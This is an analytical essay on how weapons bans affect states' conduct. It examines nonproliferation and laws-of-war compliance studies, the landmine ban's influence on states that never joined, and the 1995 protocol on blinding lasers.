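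An effect that statistics can't identify may still be real. Bressler's companion essay, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), concludes that the treaty has probably restrained proliferation, mainly because inspections make cheating riskier. No country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006, presumably because it preferred to finish the work without inspectors. Inspectors did miss a secret programme in Iraq, which by 1991 had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for one bomb. A count of known programmes will miss much of what inspections achieve, because it leaves out programmes that governments never started for fear of discovery.

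This is decent evidence for a treaty that has inspectors and the backing of powerful states ready to impose sanctions or use force. It is weaker evidence for the bans on landmines, blinding lasers and biological weapons, which rely mainly on members' promises to comply.

### Compliance with the laws of war

The political scientist James Morrow studied conduct in war, where the temptation to break a rule is greatest. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) presents a dataset covering nine issues, including chemical and biological weapons, prisoners, the bombing of cities and the treatment of civilians. Each entry records how one state treated one enemy on one issue, so Japan's treatment of American prisoners and America's treatment of Japanese prisoners are separate entries. The wars run from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's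 review of Morrow's later book.

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) reports that states generally kept the rules on chemical weapons, generally broke those protecting civilians, and had a mixed record on prisoners. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow attributes lower compliance to individual soldiers having more scope to break the rule. A frightened or vengeful soldier can shoot a prisoner, but a gas attack needs supplies, training and orders from above. This is encouraging for weapons bans, because a government that wants to comply can usually make its army do so. But it also means that high compliance with the gas ban may be due more to the nature of the weapon than to the treaty.

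Democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification had no effect on other governments' compliance. Morrow interprets a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply, which is compatible with screening, where the states that join are those that already planned to comply. If the pattern holds for weapons bans, an autocracy's ratification is weak evidence that it will comply.

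When two enemies had both ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's. Morrow and Jo suggest in *Replication data for* that a treaty strengthens reciprocity by making clear which acts count as violations, so each side knows what will provoke retaliation. In the later book *Order within anarchy*, Morrow finds that joint ratification also improved compliance. But violations tended to come early in a war, which suggests that many of the states that broke the rules had never meant to keep them.

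In the Second World War, Germany treated prisoners very differently on the western and eastern fronts, as Chilton notes, although it had ratified the relevant treaties. The western Allies had accepted the 1929 convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, which could explain the contrast. Because the comparison is between Germany's own actions on two fronts, the contrast can't come from differences between countries that sign treaties and countries that don't. But Nazi leaders also regarded the war in the east as a war of racial annihilation, and that would probably have produced the contrast even if the Soviet Union had accepted the convention.

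Much of the law of war developed as a bargain between parties with matching commitments, according to *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), and parties could suspend some rules once the enemy broke them. Under an incomplete ban that works this way, a holdout frees its enemies from the rule as well as itself. The texts of the landmine, chemical and biological weapons conventions avoid this problem by binding members whoever the enemy is, but members under attack from a holdout may not accept those terms.

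### Why these studies can't measure the effect on non-members

All of these studies compare states that accepted a rule with states that didn't, or pairs of enemies that had both accepted it with other pairs. They can measure the extra effect of membership, but the wider norm also affects non-members through stigma, the loss of suppliers or the example of their allies, so the comparison group has received part of the treatment. Matching doesn't solve this, because even a perfectly matched non-member is exposed to the norm.

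Suppose that, without a ban, each state would have a 10% chance of using a weapon in a given war. A ban lowers this to 2% for members and, because of stigma, to 6% for non-members. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the ban lowered the chance by four percentage points. It actually lowered it by eight points for members and four for non-members, so the comparison understates the effect on members by half and misses the effect on non-members.

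The comparison can also overstate the ban's effect. If the members' restraint makes the weapon more valuable to non-members, the non-members' chance of using it might rise to 14%. A study making this comparison would then report its largest effect, 12 points, even though the ban lowered the members' chance by only eight points and partly backfired by raising the non-members' chance by four.

Bressler's ideal experiment would avoid this by comparing the actual world with one in which the treaty never existed. Nobody can run that experiment, and comparing the years before and after a ban is a poor substitute because other things change at the same time. The landmine ban, for instance, came as many Cold War conflicts were ending and funding for mine clearance was growing. That is one reason its supporters and critics disagree about what the casualty figures mean.

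### Four tests for each case

Where statistics give out, Bressler recommends detailed case histories. Four tests can help with the four weapons bans.

One test is whether conduct changed after the norm appeared. If production or use was already falling at the same rate, the ban may only have recorded a decision that governments had made for other reasons. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. But a government may change course before signing a treaty because it expects one, so it is often better to measure change from when campaigners or other governments first proposed the norm. It is also important to check whether a new government, a peace settlement or a better weapon explains the change equally well.

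Restraint is better evidence of a ban's effect when it means giving up a military advantage, as when an army destroys mines it had planned to use or a government refuses to use gas in a war it is losing. Renouncing a weapon the country could never have afforded is weaker evidence, because the country would have gone without it anyway. The advantage has to be judged as it looked at the time, since a weapon that seems useless today may have seemed essential to the generals who gave it up. Their estimates need some discounting too, because armies rarely describe their own weapons as unnecessary.

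Restraint by non-members is evidence about the part of the norm that the statistical studies miss. A non-member has made no promise, and a holdout may well have refused to join because it wanted the weapon, so the usual selection effect doesn't apply. It might still hold back for reasons other than the norm, such as fear of retaliation or having no current use for the weapon. The case that the norm caused the restraint is stronger if the non-member changes its policy soon after the ban spreads, adopts the ban's own definitions, or gives up exports while its military situation stays the same.

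Internal records may show what officials took into account. Secret memos are much better evidence than public statements, because any government would like public credit for principle. A memo in which an official advises against a weapon because allies would object suggests that the norm mattered, while evidence that officials considered the ban and dismissed it counts against the norm. The available records are biased, however, because they come mostly from governments that open their archives or lose wars. An official who has already rejected a weapon because it doesn't work may also cite the norm to strengthen the case. A memo is therefore most convincing when its author wanted the weapon and gave the norm as the reason for not having it.

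## How the landmine ban affected states that never joined

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they had millions of stockpiled mines and factories able to make more. The usual selection effect, in which states join treaties they were already willing to follow, can't explain any restraint these five showed. Their conduct since the 1990s is therefore the best available test of whether a ban can influence governments that reject it.

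### From field hospitals to a treaty without the great powers

In the 1980s, Red Cross surgeons near the borders of Cambodia and Afghanistan were operating on large numbers of farmers, herders and children who had stepped on mines, often in places the soldiers had left long before. Charities that cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs saw the same injuries. When six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, they argued that the weapon itself was the problem, however carefully an army used it, because mines injure soldiers and civilians alike and keep working after a war ends.

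In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price traced how this argument spread. Campaigners attached the new ban to rules that governments already accepted, above all the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. That gave them an argument to use with governments that would never sign. A defence ministry could reject a ban on mines without much embarrassment, but it could hardly reject the protection of civilians, so it had to explain how its mines were compatible with protecting them.

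Governments first took up landmines under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where any party could block a decision. In May 1996 they settled for rules on how armies may use mines. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, for instance, and those outside fenced and guarded areas had to self-destruct after a time. Campaigners thought this far too weak. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

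At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegations could settle the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for two exceptions, one for Korea and one for the anti-personnel mines it packs with anti-vehicle mines to protect them. The other delegations refused, largely because one exception would invite more. They adopted the treaty in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December. Exceptions might have brought the United States in, but they would also have signalled to every other army that mines were acceptable when certain states used them. The treaty's supporters preferred a simple rule that could stigmatise mines everywhere, even if it didn't bind the armies most likely to fight large wars.

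### Outsiders who argue in the treaty's terms

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty like the landmine ban can change what powerful states do even if they never join. Once most states treat a weapon as illegitimate, a government that keeps it has to explain itself to allies, voters and its own officials. In Bower's account, non-members came to justify themselves in the treaty's terms. They said they shared its humanitarian aim, that their own mines were safer, or that one dangerous border left them no choice, and they seldom claimed that mines were an ordinary weapon.

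There is a fair amount of evidence that the landmine ban affected states that never joined. India says it supports the goal of a world without anti-personnel mines. Morocco has submitted the yearly reports that the treaty requires only of members. The UN General Assembly votes regularly on a resolution urging every state to join, and China has voted for it without joining.

Even without accepting the treaty, the American government also faced pressure through its allies and suppliers. Nearly every other NATO country joined, and members may not help anyone to use anti-personnel mines, so American officers planning a joint operation had to do without the mines or work around their allies' obligations. Norway had the United States remove American mines from Norwegian depots. In 1997 campaigners identified 47 American companies that had made mines or parts for them, and 17 of these, including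 Motorola, agreed to stop.

States can invoke the landmine ban without limiting their own use of mines. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of breaking the Mine Ban Treaty while Russia itself was laying mines across Ukraine on a large scale. Bower's argument predicts this kind of language, but Russia showed no restraint. A shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence by itself that the norm limits behavior. It is better evidence when a government gives something up to make its justification believable, as the United States did several times.

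### The United States as a test

American policy changed repeatedly while the country remained outside the treaty.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress halts exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, and later renews the halt |
| 2004 | George W. Bush rejects the treaty but promises to stop using mines that stay live indefinitely after 2010 |
| 2014 | Barack Obama ends production and limits use to the Korean peninsula |
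| 2020 | Donald Trump again allows self-destructing mines in any region |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores the Korean limit and rules out most transfers |
| 2024 | Biden approves two transfers to Ukraine |
| 2025 | A Pentagon memo cancels the 2022 limits |

American use of landmines changed much less than American policy did. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces scattered about 118,000 mines over Iraq and Kuwait, roughly 28,000 of them anti-personnel. Over the next three decades, through wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, the only anti-personnel mine use the US government acknowledged was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

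The American record fits a limited military need for mines about as well as it fits the influence of the ban. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no evidence in the military's records that the mines American forces scattered in the 1991 Gulf War had killed or injured any Iraqi soldiers or held up their movements. Some commanders had avoided mines because they feared for their own troops' safety and freedom to move. An army that usually attacks, and does so quickly, has less use for mines than one that expects an invasion.

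The written rules don't explain why American forces used so few mines either. Until 2014, and again between 2020 and 2022, American policy let commanders use self-destructing mines in most of the world, but apart from a single munition in 2002 they apparently didn't. They may have been concerned about how allies would react, but they could just as well have had little need of the weapon.

Exports are better evidence, because stopping them meant giving up something of value. The United States sold or gave away more than four million anti-personnel mines between 1969 and 1992, then stopped. The treaty came five years later, so it can't have caused the halt, but the concern about civilian injuries that led to the treaty had already reached Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy, who sponsored the halt, had met a boy in Central America who had lost a leg to a mine. The American decision then helped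 the campaign for a ban, because other governments announced export halts too. American policy and the campaign influenced each other, and simply comparing American conduct before and after 1997 would miss most of that influence.

The policies of 2004 and 2014 are also hard to explain by military convenience alone. Bush's administration had no sympathy for the treaty, but it defended American mines by arguing that they destroy themselves and so spare civilians. That defence required it to give up the older mines that don't. In March 2014 General Martin Dempsey, the country's most senior officer, told Congress that mines were an important tool. Within about six months Obama had ended production and confined use to Korea, and officials said this brought American policy everywhere else into line with the treaty's main requirements. This is decent evidence that the treaty influenced a state that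 had refused to sign it, though Obama gave up only what the army could most easily do without and kept the exception for the one place where it had a detailed plan to use mines.

Ukraine was a harder test because mines had an obvious use there. Russia had begun sending infantry forward on foot, and Ukraine was short of soldiers to stop them. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes this as an apparent reversal of the 1992 export halt. Biden's 2022 policy had ruled out such transfers, and Ukraine, as a member of the treaty, had promised never to acquire the mines.

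American officials defended the decision, as usual, by pointing out that the mines' batteries would run down within about two weeks and that Ukraine had promised to keep the mines out of populated areas. Those conditions may have spared some civilians, so the norm may still have had some effect on how the mines were used. But it didn't prevent the transfer, which seems to have done the United States little political damage. Human Rights Watch recorded that mine survivors joined a protest against the transfer at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, which began days after the first announcement. Landmine Monitor calls the other members' public reaction to the transfer and the treaty's other recent troubles "relatively muted".

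In a Pentagon memo of December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, cancelling the 2022 policy and calling for a new one without its geographical limits. Members of the treaty have to give notice before they leave, but an American president can drop a national policy at once without giving other governments grounds for a legal complaint. Three decades of restraint had left the United States with habits and alliances that made mines awkward to use, but a new administration did not have to continue that restraint.

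In March 2026, mines scattered from the air turned up in Iran. All the mines that investigators identified were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover. Even if American aircraft dropped them, they don't show whether the United States has gone back to using anti-personnel mines. The air-dropped system of 1991 released both kinds together, about three anti-vehicle mines for each anti-personnel one, so a small sample could easily contain only anti-vehicle mines.

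### Fewer producers and almost no open trade

A ban can also affect outsiders that feel no shame, by making the weapon harder to buy. Before the 1990s, armies and rebel groups could buy mines from many suppliers, including Italian companies, which sold them widely. Italy and most of the other producers joined the treaty. Landmine Monitor's 2025 list of 12 producers includes the four states that appear to be active, along with Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam.

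Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, also former producers outside the treaty, are not on that list. The list may already be too short, because Finland, one of the five European states that left the treaty in 2026, is moving to restart production (Newdick 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*).

The number of producers fell from more than 50 to 12, but that is a poor guide to the number of mines made. Russia and China could probably supply the whole world. The spread of mines depends on whether the remaining producers sell them, and they have mostly stopped selling openly. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore and South Korea announced limits on exports while staying outside the treaty. The remaining trade in the following decades was mostly small and secret.

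By 2000, most potential customers had joined the treaty and could no longer buy mines, so governments outside the treaty gave up little by banning exports. Their export bans were still an effect of the treaty, because its members' decision not to buy had made selling less worthwhile. The effect is not permanent. Iran advertised anti-personnel mines for export in 2024 or 2025, and the American transfers showed that a large stock can return to circulation within weeks.

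Members have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 94 of them have finished destroying their stockpiles. Teams clearing land in member states destroyed at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines in 2024. At that rate, clearing 55 million mines from the ground would take about 520 years. Most of the stockpiled mines would never have been laid, but if only one in a hundred had been, there would have been 550,000 more mines to clear, or about five years of work. Stockpiled mines can also be looted. In Libya, which stayed outside the treaty, Muammar Gaddafi's forces laid mines during the 2011 civil war while looters emptied unguarded arms depots.

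A large part of the apparent fall in world stocks is a correction of early guesses. In 1999 campaigners put the total at more than 250 million anti-personnel mines, including 110 million in China. China later said it had fewer than five million, and Russia disclosed a stock less than half as large as campaigners had assumed. The figure of 55 million is firmer because it comes from members' own declarations, although no permanent inspectorate has checked them.

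### Armed groups and improvised mines

Ending the trade in a weapon works only if buyers can't make it themselves. An improvised mine needs some explosive, a container and a switch that closes when somebody steps on it. Armed groups have recently built such mines in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. The treaty covers these mines because it defines a mine by what sets it off, not by who made it. But armed groups can't join the treaty, which is open only to states.

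These groups now mostly use improvised mines instead of factory-made ones. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the casualties recorded in 2024, and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. At least 25 member states are known or believed to have land contaminated by improvised mines, and *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that their use is increasing. This substitution doesn't entirely cancel the ban's effect on supply, because a group that builds each mine by hand will probably lay fewer than one that can buy them in bulk. Nobody knows how many fewer, though, and some improvised mines contain much more explosive than a typical factory-made one.

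Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, asks armed groups to sign a pledge called the Deed of Commitment, which contains the same total ban as the treaty and lets Geneva Call visit to check compliance. More than 50 groups have signed. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed about 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. The main rebel army in southern Sudan signed in 2001, and Geneva Call thinks this made it easier for the Sudanese government to ratify the treaty two years later. That is plausible, because a government loses less by giving up a weapon that its enemy has already given up.

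The evidence that the pledges change behaviour in general is weaker. Much of it comes from Geneva Call's own monitoring and from the groups themselves. The groups also choose whether to sign. Tanisha Fazal and Margarita Konaev, in *Homelands versus Minelands* (2019), found that groups fighting for a state of their own were more likely to commit. Such groups need other governments to recognise them eventually, so a reputation for restraint helps them. Islamic State, which mined whole towns in Iraq and Syria, had no interest in such recognition. In Myanmar several smaller groups signed, while the larger Kachin and Karen forces didn't. The pledges may well have spared people in places such as Western Sahara, but they have helped least where armed groups lay the most mines.

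Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups still used anti-personnel mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. Their governments had given up the weapon, but people were still stepping on mines laid by the governments' opponents.

### Governments that used mines anyway

Some non-members have shown no sign of restraint. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since Landmine Monitor's first edition in 1999, and has used more of them in the past two years. Its opponents also use mines widely, and nearly two thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination, according to a Landmine Monitor researcher quoted by the Associated Press in November 2026. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022. Iran and North Korea have reportedly laid them along their borders.

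India's conduct shows that a government can speak in favour of the ban in peacetime and still lay mines in a crisis. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India laid perhaps as many as two million mines along its border with Pakistan over the following months, and Pakistan laid its own. The treaty had been signed in Ottawa four years earlier, and the campaign against mines was close to its greatest influence. India has not laid mines on that scale since, but it also has not faced a similar mobilisation lasting most of a year.

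These governments have little in common, except that none of them cared much about stigma at the time. Myanmar's generals and Russia's leaders were already under sanctions for much worse things, so condemnation for using mines added little. India thought it might soon be at war with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Mines are also easy for a large state to make at home, so nobody could stop these armies by refusing to sell to them.

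### What the casualty figures measure

Recorded casualties rose from 6,279 in 2024 to 6,929 in 2025, when at least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Critics of the treaty often point to such increases. Ted Bromund, a long-standing opponent at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that casualties rise when fighting spreads and fall when it stops, regardless of which states have signed the treaty.

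Yearly landmine casualties have largely followed the course of wars rather than changes in treaty membership. In 2013 monitors recorded about 3,300 casualties, roughly a third of the 1999 rate. By 2016 the number had passed 9,000 because of wars in Afghanistan, Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, although the treaty's membership had barely changed. In 2025 Myanmar and Syria together accounted for half of all recorded casualties. The treaty's supporters often point out that both countries are outside it, but both have also had severe civil wars. Afghanistan, which is a member, had the third-highest number of casualties in 2024, with 624.

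Casualties are a poor measure of how much armies use mines in any given year, because a mine can explode decades after it is buried. Of the 32 member states with a current deadline for clearing their land, 26 have been clearing it for 20 years or more. If, for example, 5% of the mines in a country explode or are cleared each year, 60% are still there ten years after the last one was laid. If twice as many people then walk and farm on that land as during the war, casualties will be 20% higher than when the fighting ended, even though nobody has laid a new mine.

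Casualties in Syria rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. That increase of 587 is equal to about 90% of the worldwide rise. Myanmar's total fell from 2,029 to 1,891. So the five-year high in 2025 mostly reflects mines and shells left over from a war that had largely ended. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) names new use, production and acquisition of mines as contributors to the toll, but the change between the two years doesn't measure their effect.

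The totals also include casualties from weapons the treaty doesn't cover, such as anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells and the remains of cluster bombs. Factory-made and improvised anti-personnel mines caused 3,617 of the 6,279 casualties recorded in 2024. The other 42% came from these other explosives or from mines that nobody could classify. Reporting is also uneven, so a country where nobody keeps records can look safer than one with good hospitals and a working press. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, and by November the count had risen to 1,891.

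Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, which the ban was supposed to make scarce, tripled between 2020 and 2024 and reached their highest level since 2011. Some of the mines were old, but such a steep rise during years of heavy use in Myanmar and Ukraine suggests that the ban does very little to limit supply once governments with their own factories go to war.

### Whether fewer wars or a useless weapon explain the restraint

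Bromund's objection leaves open whether governments at war lay fewer mines than they would have without the ban. If the restraint of the past three decades only reflected a more peaceful world, mine use should have risen again when wars did. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946. Yet Landmine Monitor found that only four non-member governments used mines between mid-2024 and October 2025, though it also reported growing signs of use by Ukraine and a disputed accusation by Thailand against Cambodia. In 1999 and early 2000, when there were fewer conflicts, the campaign's researchers counted 11 governments using mines.

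That comparison is imperfect because governments may hide their mine use better now. The earlier count was also made when the treaty already existed, so it doesn't show how many governments would lay mines without one. In addition, most of today's wars are against rebels, and armies may prefer drones and patrols to minefields in such wars. Even so, a lack of wars can't explain why so few governments now lay mines.

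Landmines' low military value is a stronger rival explanation for why governments gave them up. The Red Cross commissioned a review of 26 conflicts since 1940, published in 1996 as *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* The officers who worked on it doubted that mines had ever decided the outcome of a war. If they were right, governments gave up a weapon they hardly needed. However, the Red Cross was campaigning for a ban at the time, and the review helped make mines look dispensable. Persuading governments that a weapon isn't worth having is one way a campaign can work. Before the review, armies had ordered, stored and laid mines by the million, and few had asked for such an assessment.

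Russia, Myanmar and armed groups in 13 countries still lay mines, presumably because they work, and Ukraine accepted them even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation. Mines help a weaker army hold a long front but are of little use to an army with air superiority that wants to keep moving. Most of the states outside the treaty that held back longest could manage without them. Their own officers already had doubts about mines, and the ban seems to have settled a close decision by adding trouble with allies and the loss of customers. India had no such doubts in 2001 and laid its mines within weeks.

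## Banning a weapon before armies depend on it: blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, when no army depended on them. By the time campaigners proposed a ban on landmines, in contrast, armies had millions of mines in store and plans that relied on them. Blinding lasers usually cause permanent damage, and they need little power to do so because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, concentrating its energy about 100,000 times.

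### From science fiction to a signed contract

Sweden first suggested a ban on blinding lasers in the 1970s, without success. In 1986 it tried again, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an account of the negotiations, the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that a few states interested in the weapon objected and most of the others thought it was science fiction.

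The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of laser specialists, doctors, officers and lawyers between 1989 and 1991. They had to answer the objection that a soldier is better off blind than dead. ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), a reprint of an opinion by the US Army's top lawyer, argues that laser injuries are more humane than wounds from shells or bullets, which often kill. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, replies that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of casualties, and that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days. So for most people a laser would hit, the alternative to blindness is a wound they would survive. This is a good point, although Peters worked for Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban.

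Many governments remained indifferent until the weapon was about to go on sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American laser weapon programmes. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device. It could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away, though its maker described it as a device for finding and jamming enemy optics.

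At preparatory talks that January, the United States was the only country to oppose having a protocol. In July, 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to change its position. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 working LCMS units and 25 for training, the first of about 2,500 it planned to buy. The next day, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and backed negotiations for a ban. The Pentagon cancelled LCMS on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, which they adopted on 13 October.

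American work on laser weapons continued. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes LCMS as one of about a dozen active projects and proposals. Another was the Saber 203, a less powerful laser that Marines had used in Somalia to scare off a crowd by lighting up one man's chest. Lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs also stayed in service. Norinco seems to have taken the ZM-87 off the market soon after the conference, although by one account it made about 22 of them and stopped production only in 2000.

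### What the protocol forbids and what it leaves legal

Article 1 covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army keep a blinding laser by giving it a second function. The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to word the ban so that it applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

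Austria pushed for the ban on transfers because a member could otherwise supply the weapon to a non-member that was free to use it. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so production stayed legal.

Article 4 counts people as blind if, using both eyes, they can't see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. By that measure, a soldier who loses one eye is not blind. Eye specialists told the delegates that the scale was poorly suited to laser injuries, which destroy patches of the retina, but some delegations insisted on a numerical threshold.

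The largest exemption concerns optical equipment. Article 1 protects only the naked eye and the eye with glasses or contact lenses, and Article 3 exempts incidental blindness, including blindness caused by lasers used against optical equipment. China's Type 99 tank, for example, carries a laser for disabling the rangefinders of enemy tanks. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* points out that this laser could also blind a gunner and would still be legal.

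Article 3's exemption makes sense when the target is a camera connected to a screen, because the laser can ruin the sensor without reaching anyone's eyes. But a laser aimed at binoculars doesn't damage them, and the lenses concentrate the beam into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 can't excuse it. That is the more natural reading of "incidental", but the protocol doesn't state it explicitly and has no inspectorate to investigate a disputed case.

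Dazzlers, which blind people temporarily with bright light, are legal because they are not designed to cause permanent damage. But as Doswald-Beck notes, any laser that dazzles at one range will blind at a shorter one. Once a beam has spread well beyond its original width, its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance, so it is about 100 times as strong at 100 metres as at 1,000. An army could therefore honestly describe a weapon as a long-range dazzler even though it would destroy the sight of anyone standing close. Article 2 requires "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training, but lets each government judge what is feasible.

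Within weeks of the protocol's adoption, a US Army legal memo suggested that it prohibited only mass blinding. That reading would have left it legal to blind individual soldiers, which would have removed most of the ban. Perry rejected it in May 1996 under pressure from two members of Congress.

Most delegations would have accepted a general ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States refused, saying that a soldier who accidentally blinded somebody with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The protocol instead banned only laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) credits this narrower wording with bringing in many of the major military powers. In 1997, landmine negotiators chose a broader ban, and the United States did not join.

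### Confirmed events and suspected ones

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, finds that no party to the protocol has ever violated it and that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* asserts that nobody has ever produced them, which is hard to reconcile with the ZM-87. Britain had also put the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s. Doswald-Beck counts it as a blinding laser, but the British government mentioned only temporary dazzle.

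Reports of laser injuries to aircrew go back to the Cold War. American officials said in the 1980s that a laser on a Soviet ship had impaired a co-pilot's vision for ten minutes. Two laser specialists doubted this, because a flash can impair vision for that long without injuring the eye only if the eye has adapted to the dark, and nobody else on board reported a bright light. There is firmer evidence that lasers injured at least two Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, but the protocol didn't exist yet, so neither case violated it.

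In 1997 two men in a helicopter reported eye injuries after flying near the Kapitan Man, a Russian merchant ship. They apparently suffered lasting harm, but nobody ever confirmed that the ship carried a laser.

The case most often linked to the ZM-87 dates from March 2003, when laser detectors went off in two American Apache helicopters near the border between the Koreas. A US Army spokesman told UPI (2003) that neither pilot was hurt and that such detections happened occasionally along the border. The link to the ZM-87 came from unnamed intelligence officials, who told the Washington Times that North Korea seemed to have acquired the weapon, according to Stars and Stripes' *U.S. says Apache copters were targeted by laser weapons near Korean DMZ*. In *South Korea* (2003), an entry on a laser safety website, an Army spokesperson says it was unknown whether North Korea was responsible and that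 its forces widely use laser rangefinders and target designators. Either could have set off the detectors. Even if the officials were right, North Korea would not have broken the protocol, because it had never joined, and China would have broken it only by supplying the weapons after becoming bound.

China also has several hand-held laser weapons. RSIS (2018), from a Singaporean school of international studies, lists two with "blinding laser weapon" in their names. The names are suspicious, but they don't establish whether the designers meant the blindness to be permanent. China could legally make the weapons even if they did.

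The LY-1, a naval laser that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025, is a much weaker case for a violation. China presents it as a defence against missiles and drones. Army Recognition's *China's LY-1 Naval Laser Claims 180–250kW Outmuscling US HELIOS* (2025) takes its 180–250 kW figure from a Chinese magazine that gave few test details. A beam near that strength could blind people, but that doesn't make blinding one of its intended functions. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, reviewed similar British, Israeli and South Korean weapons in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025). He thinks such weapons are very unlikely to fall under Article 1, though their users must still take precautions to protect people's eyes.

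Without inspections, a few violations could have gone undetected. A single soldier with a damaged retina may never learn what caused it, since the beam is silent and can be invisible. Widespread use would be much harder to hide, because army doctors would see large numbers of soldiers with the same unusual burns. So it is fairly safe to conclude that no army has regularly blinded its enemies with lasers.

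### Why armies held back

One possible reason is that the weapon wasn't very useful. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator can't easily tell whether it has hit anyone. The American military had cancelled two earlier laser weapons in 1983 and 1986, when no ban was in prospect. It took prototypes to the Gulf War but never used them. By 1995 it had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one. Still, the Army was willing to pay between $85,000 and $100,000 for each LCMS, so some officers must have expected it to be useful.

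Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained the American reversal by saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. He didn't say which reason mattered more. But revulsion probably had some effect, because the United States gave up more than the protocol required. The protocol doesn't forbid production, and the Army could have defended LCMS as a weapon against optics, as the Pentagon had been doing that summer. Before the policy changed, the American commander in Somalia had forbidden his troops to use lasers even for dazzling.

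Revulsion is a less convincing explanation for why some other governments held back. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. None of them is confirmed to have used one to blind enemy soldiers. Syria used chemical weapons in 2013, so disgust alone is unlikely to have kept it from using lasers, and it may have had easier ways to hurt people.

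Rich countries had a reason to want a ban because they feared for their own soldiers. Their troops and aircrews relied heavily on optics, which make laser injuries worse, and the US Marine Corps warned that men looking towards the enemy through binoculars or rangefinders risked permanent blindness. Few potential enemies could have retaliated with lasers in 1995, but rich countries feared a future in which everyone had them. The Red Cross expected the weapon to cost no more than an ordinary rifle once it was mass-produced, and participants at its 1991 meeting thought that developed countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. When the Pentagon announced the end of LCMS, one reason it gave was the chance to stop proliferation.

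Armies gave up little by accepting the ban because they had legal substitutes. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, wreck sensors and dazzle people, and they could still shoot enemy soldiers instead of blinding them. Crootof notes that American forces in Iraq used dazzlers, which can often achieve the same military purpose as a permanently blinding weapon.

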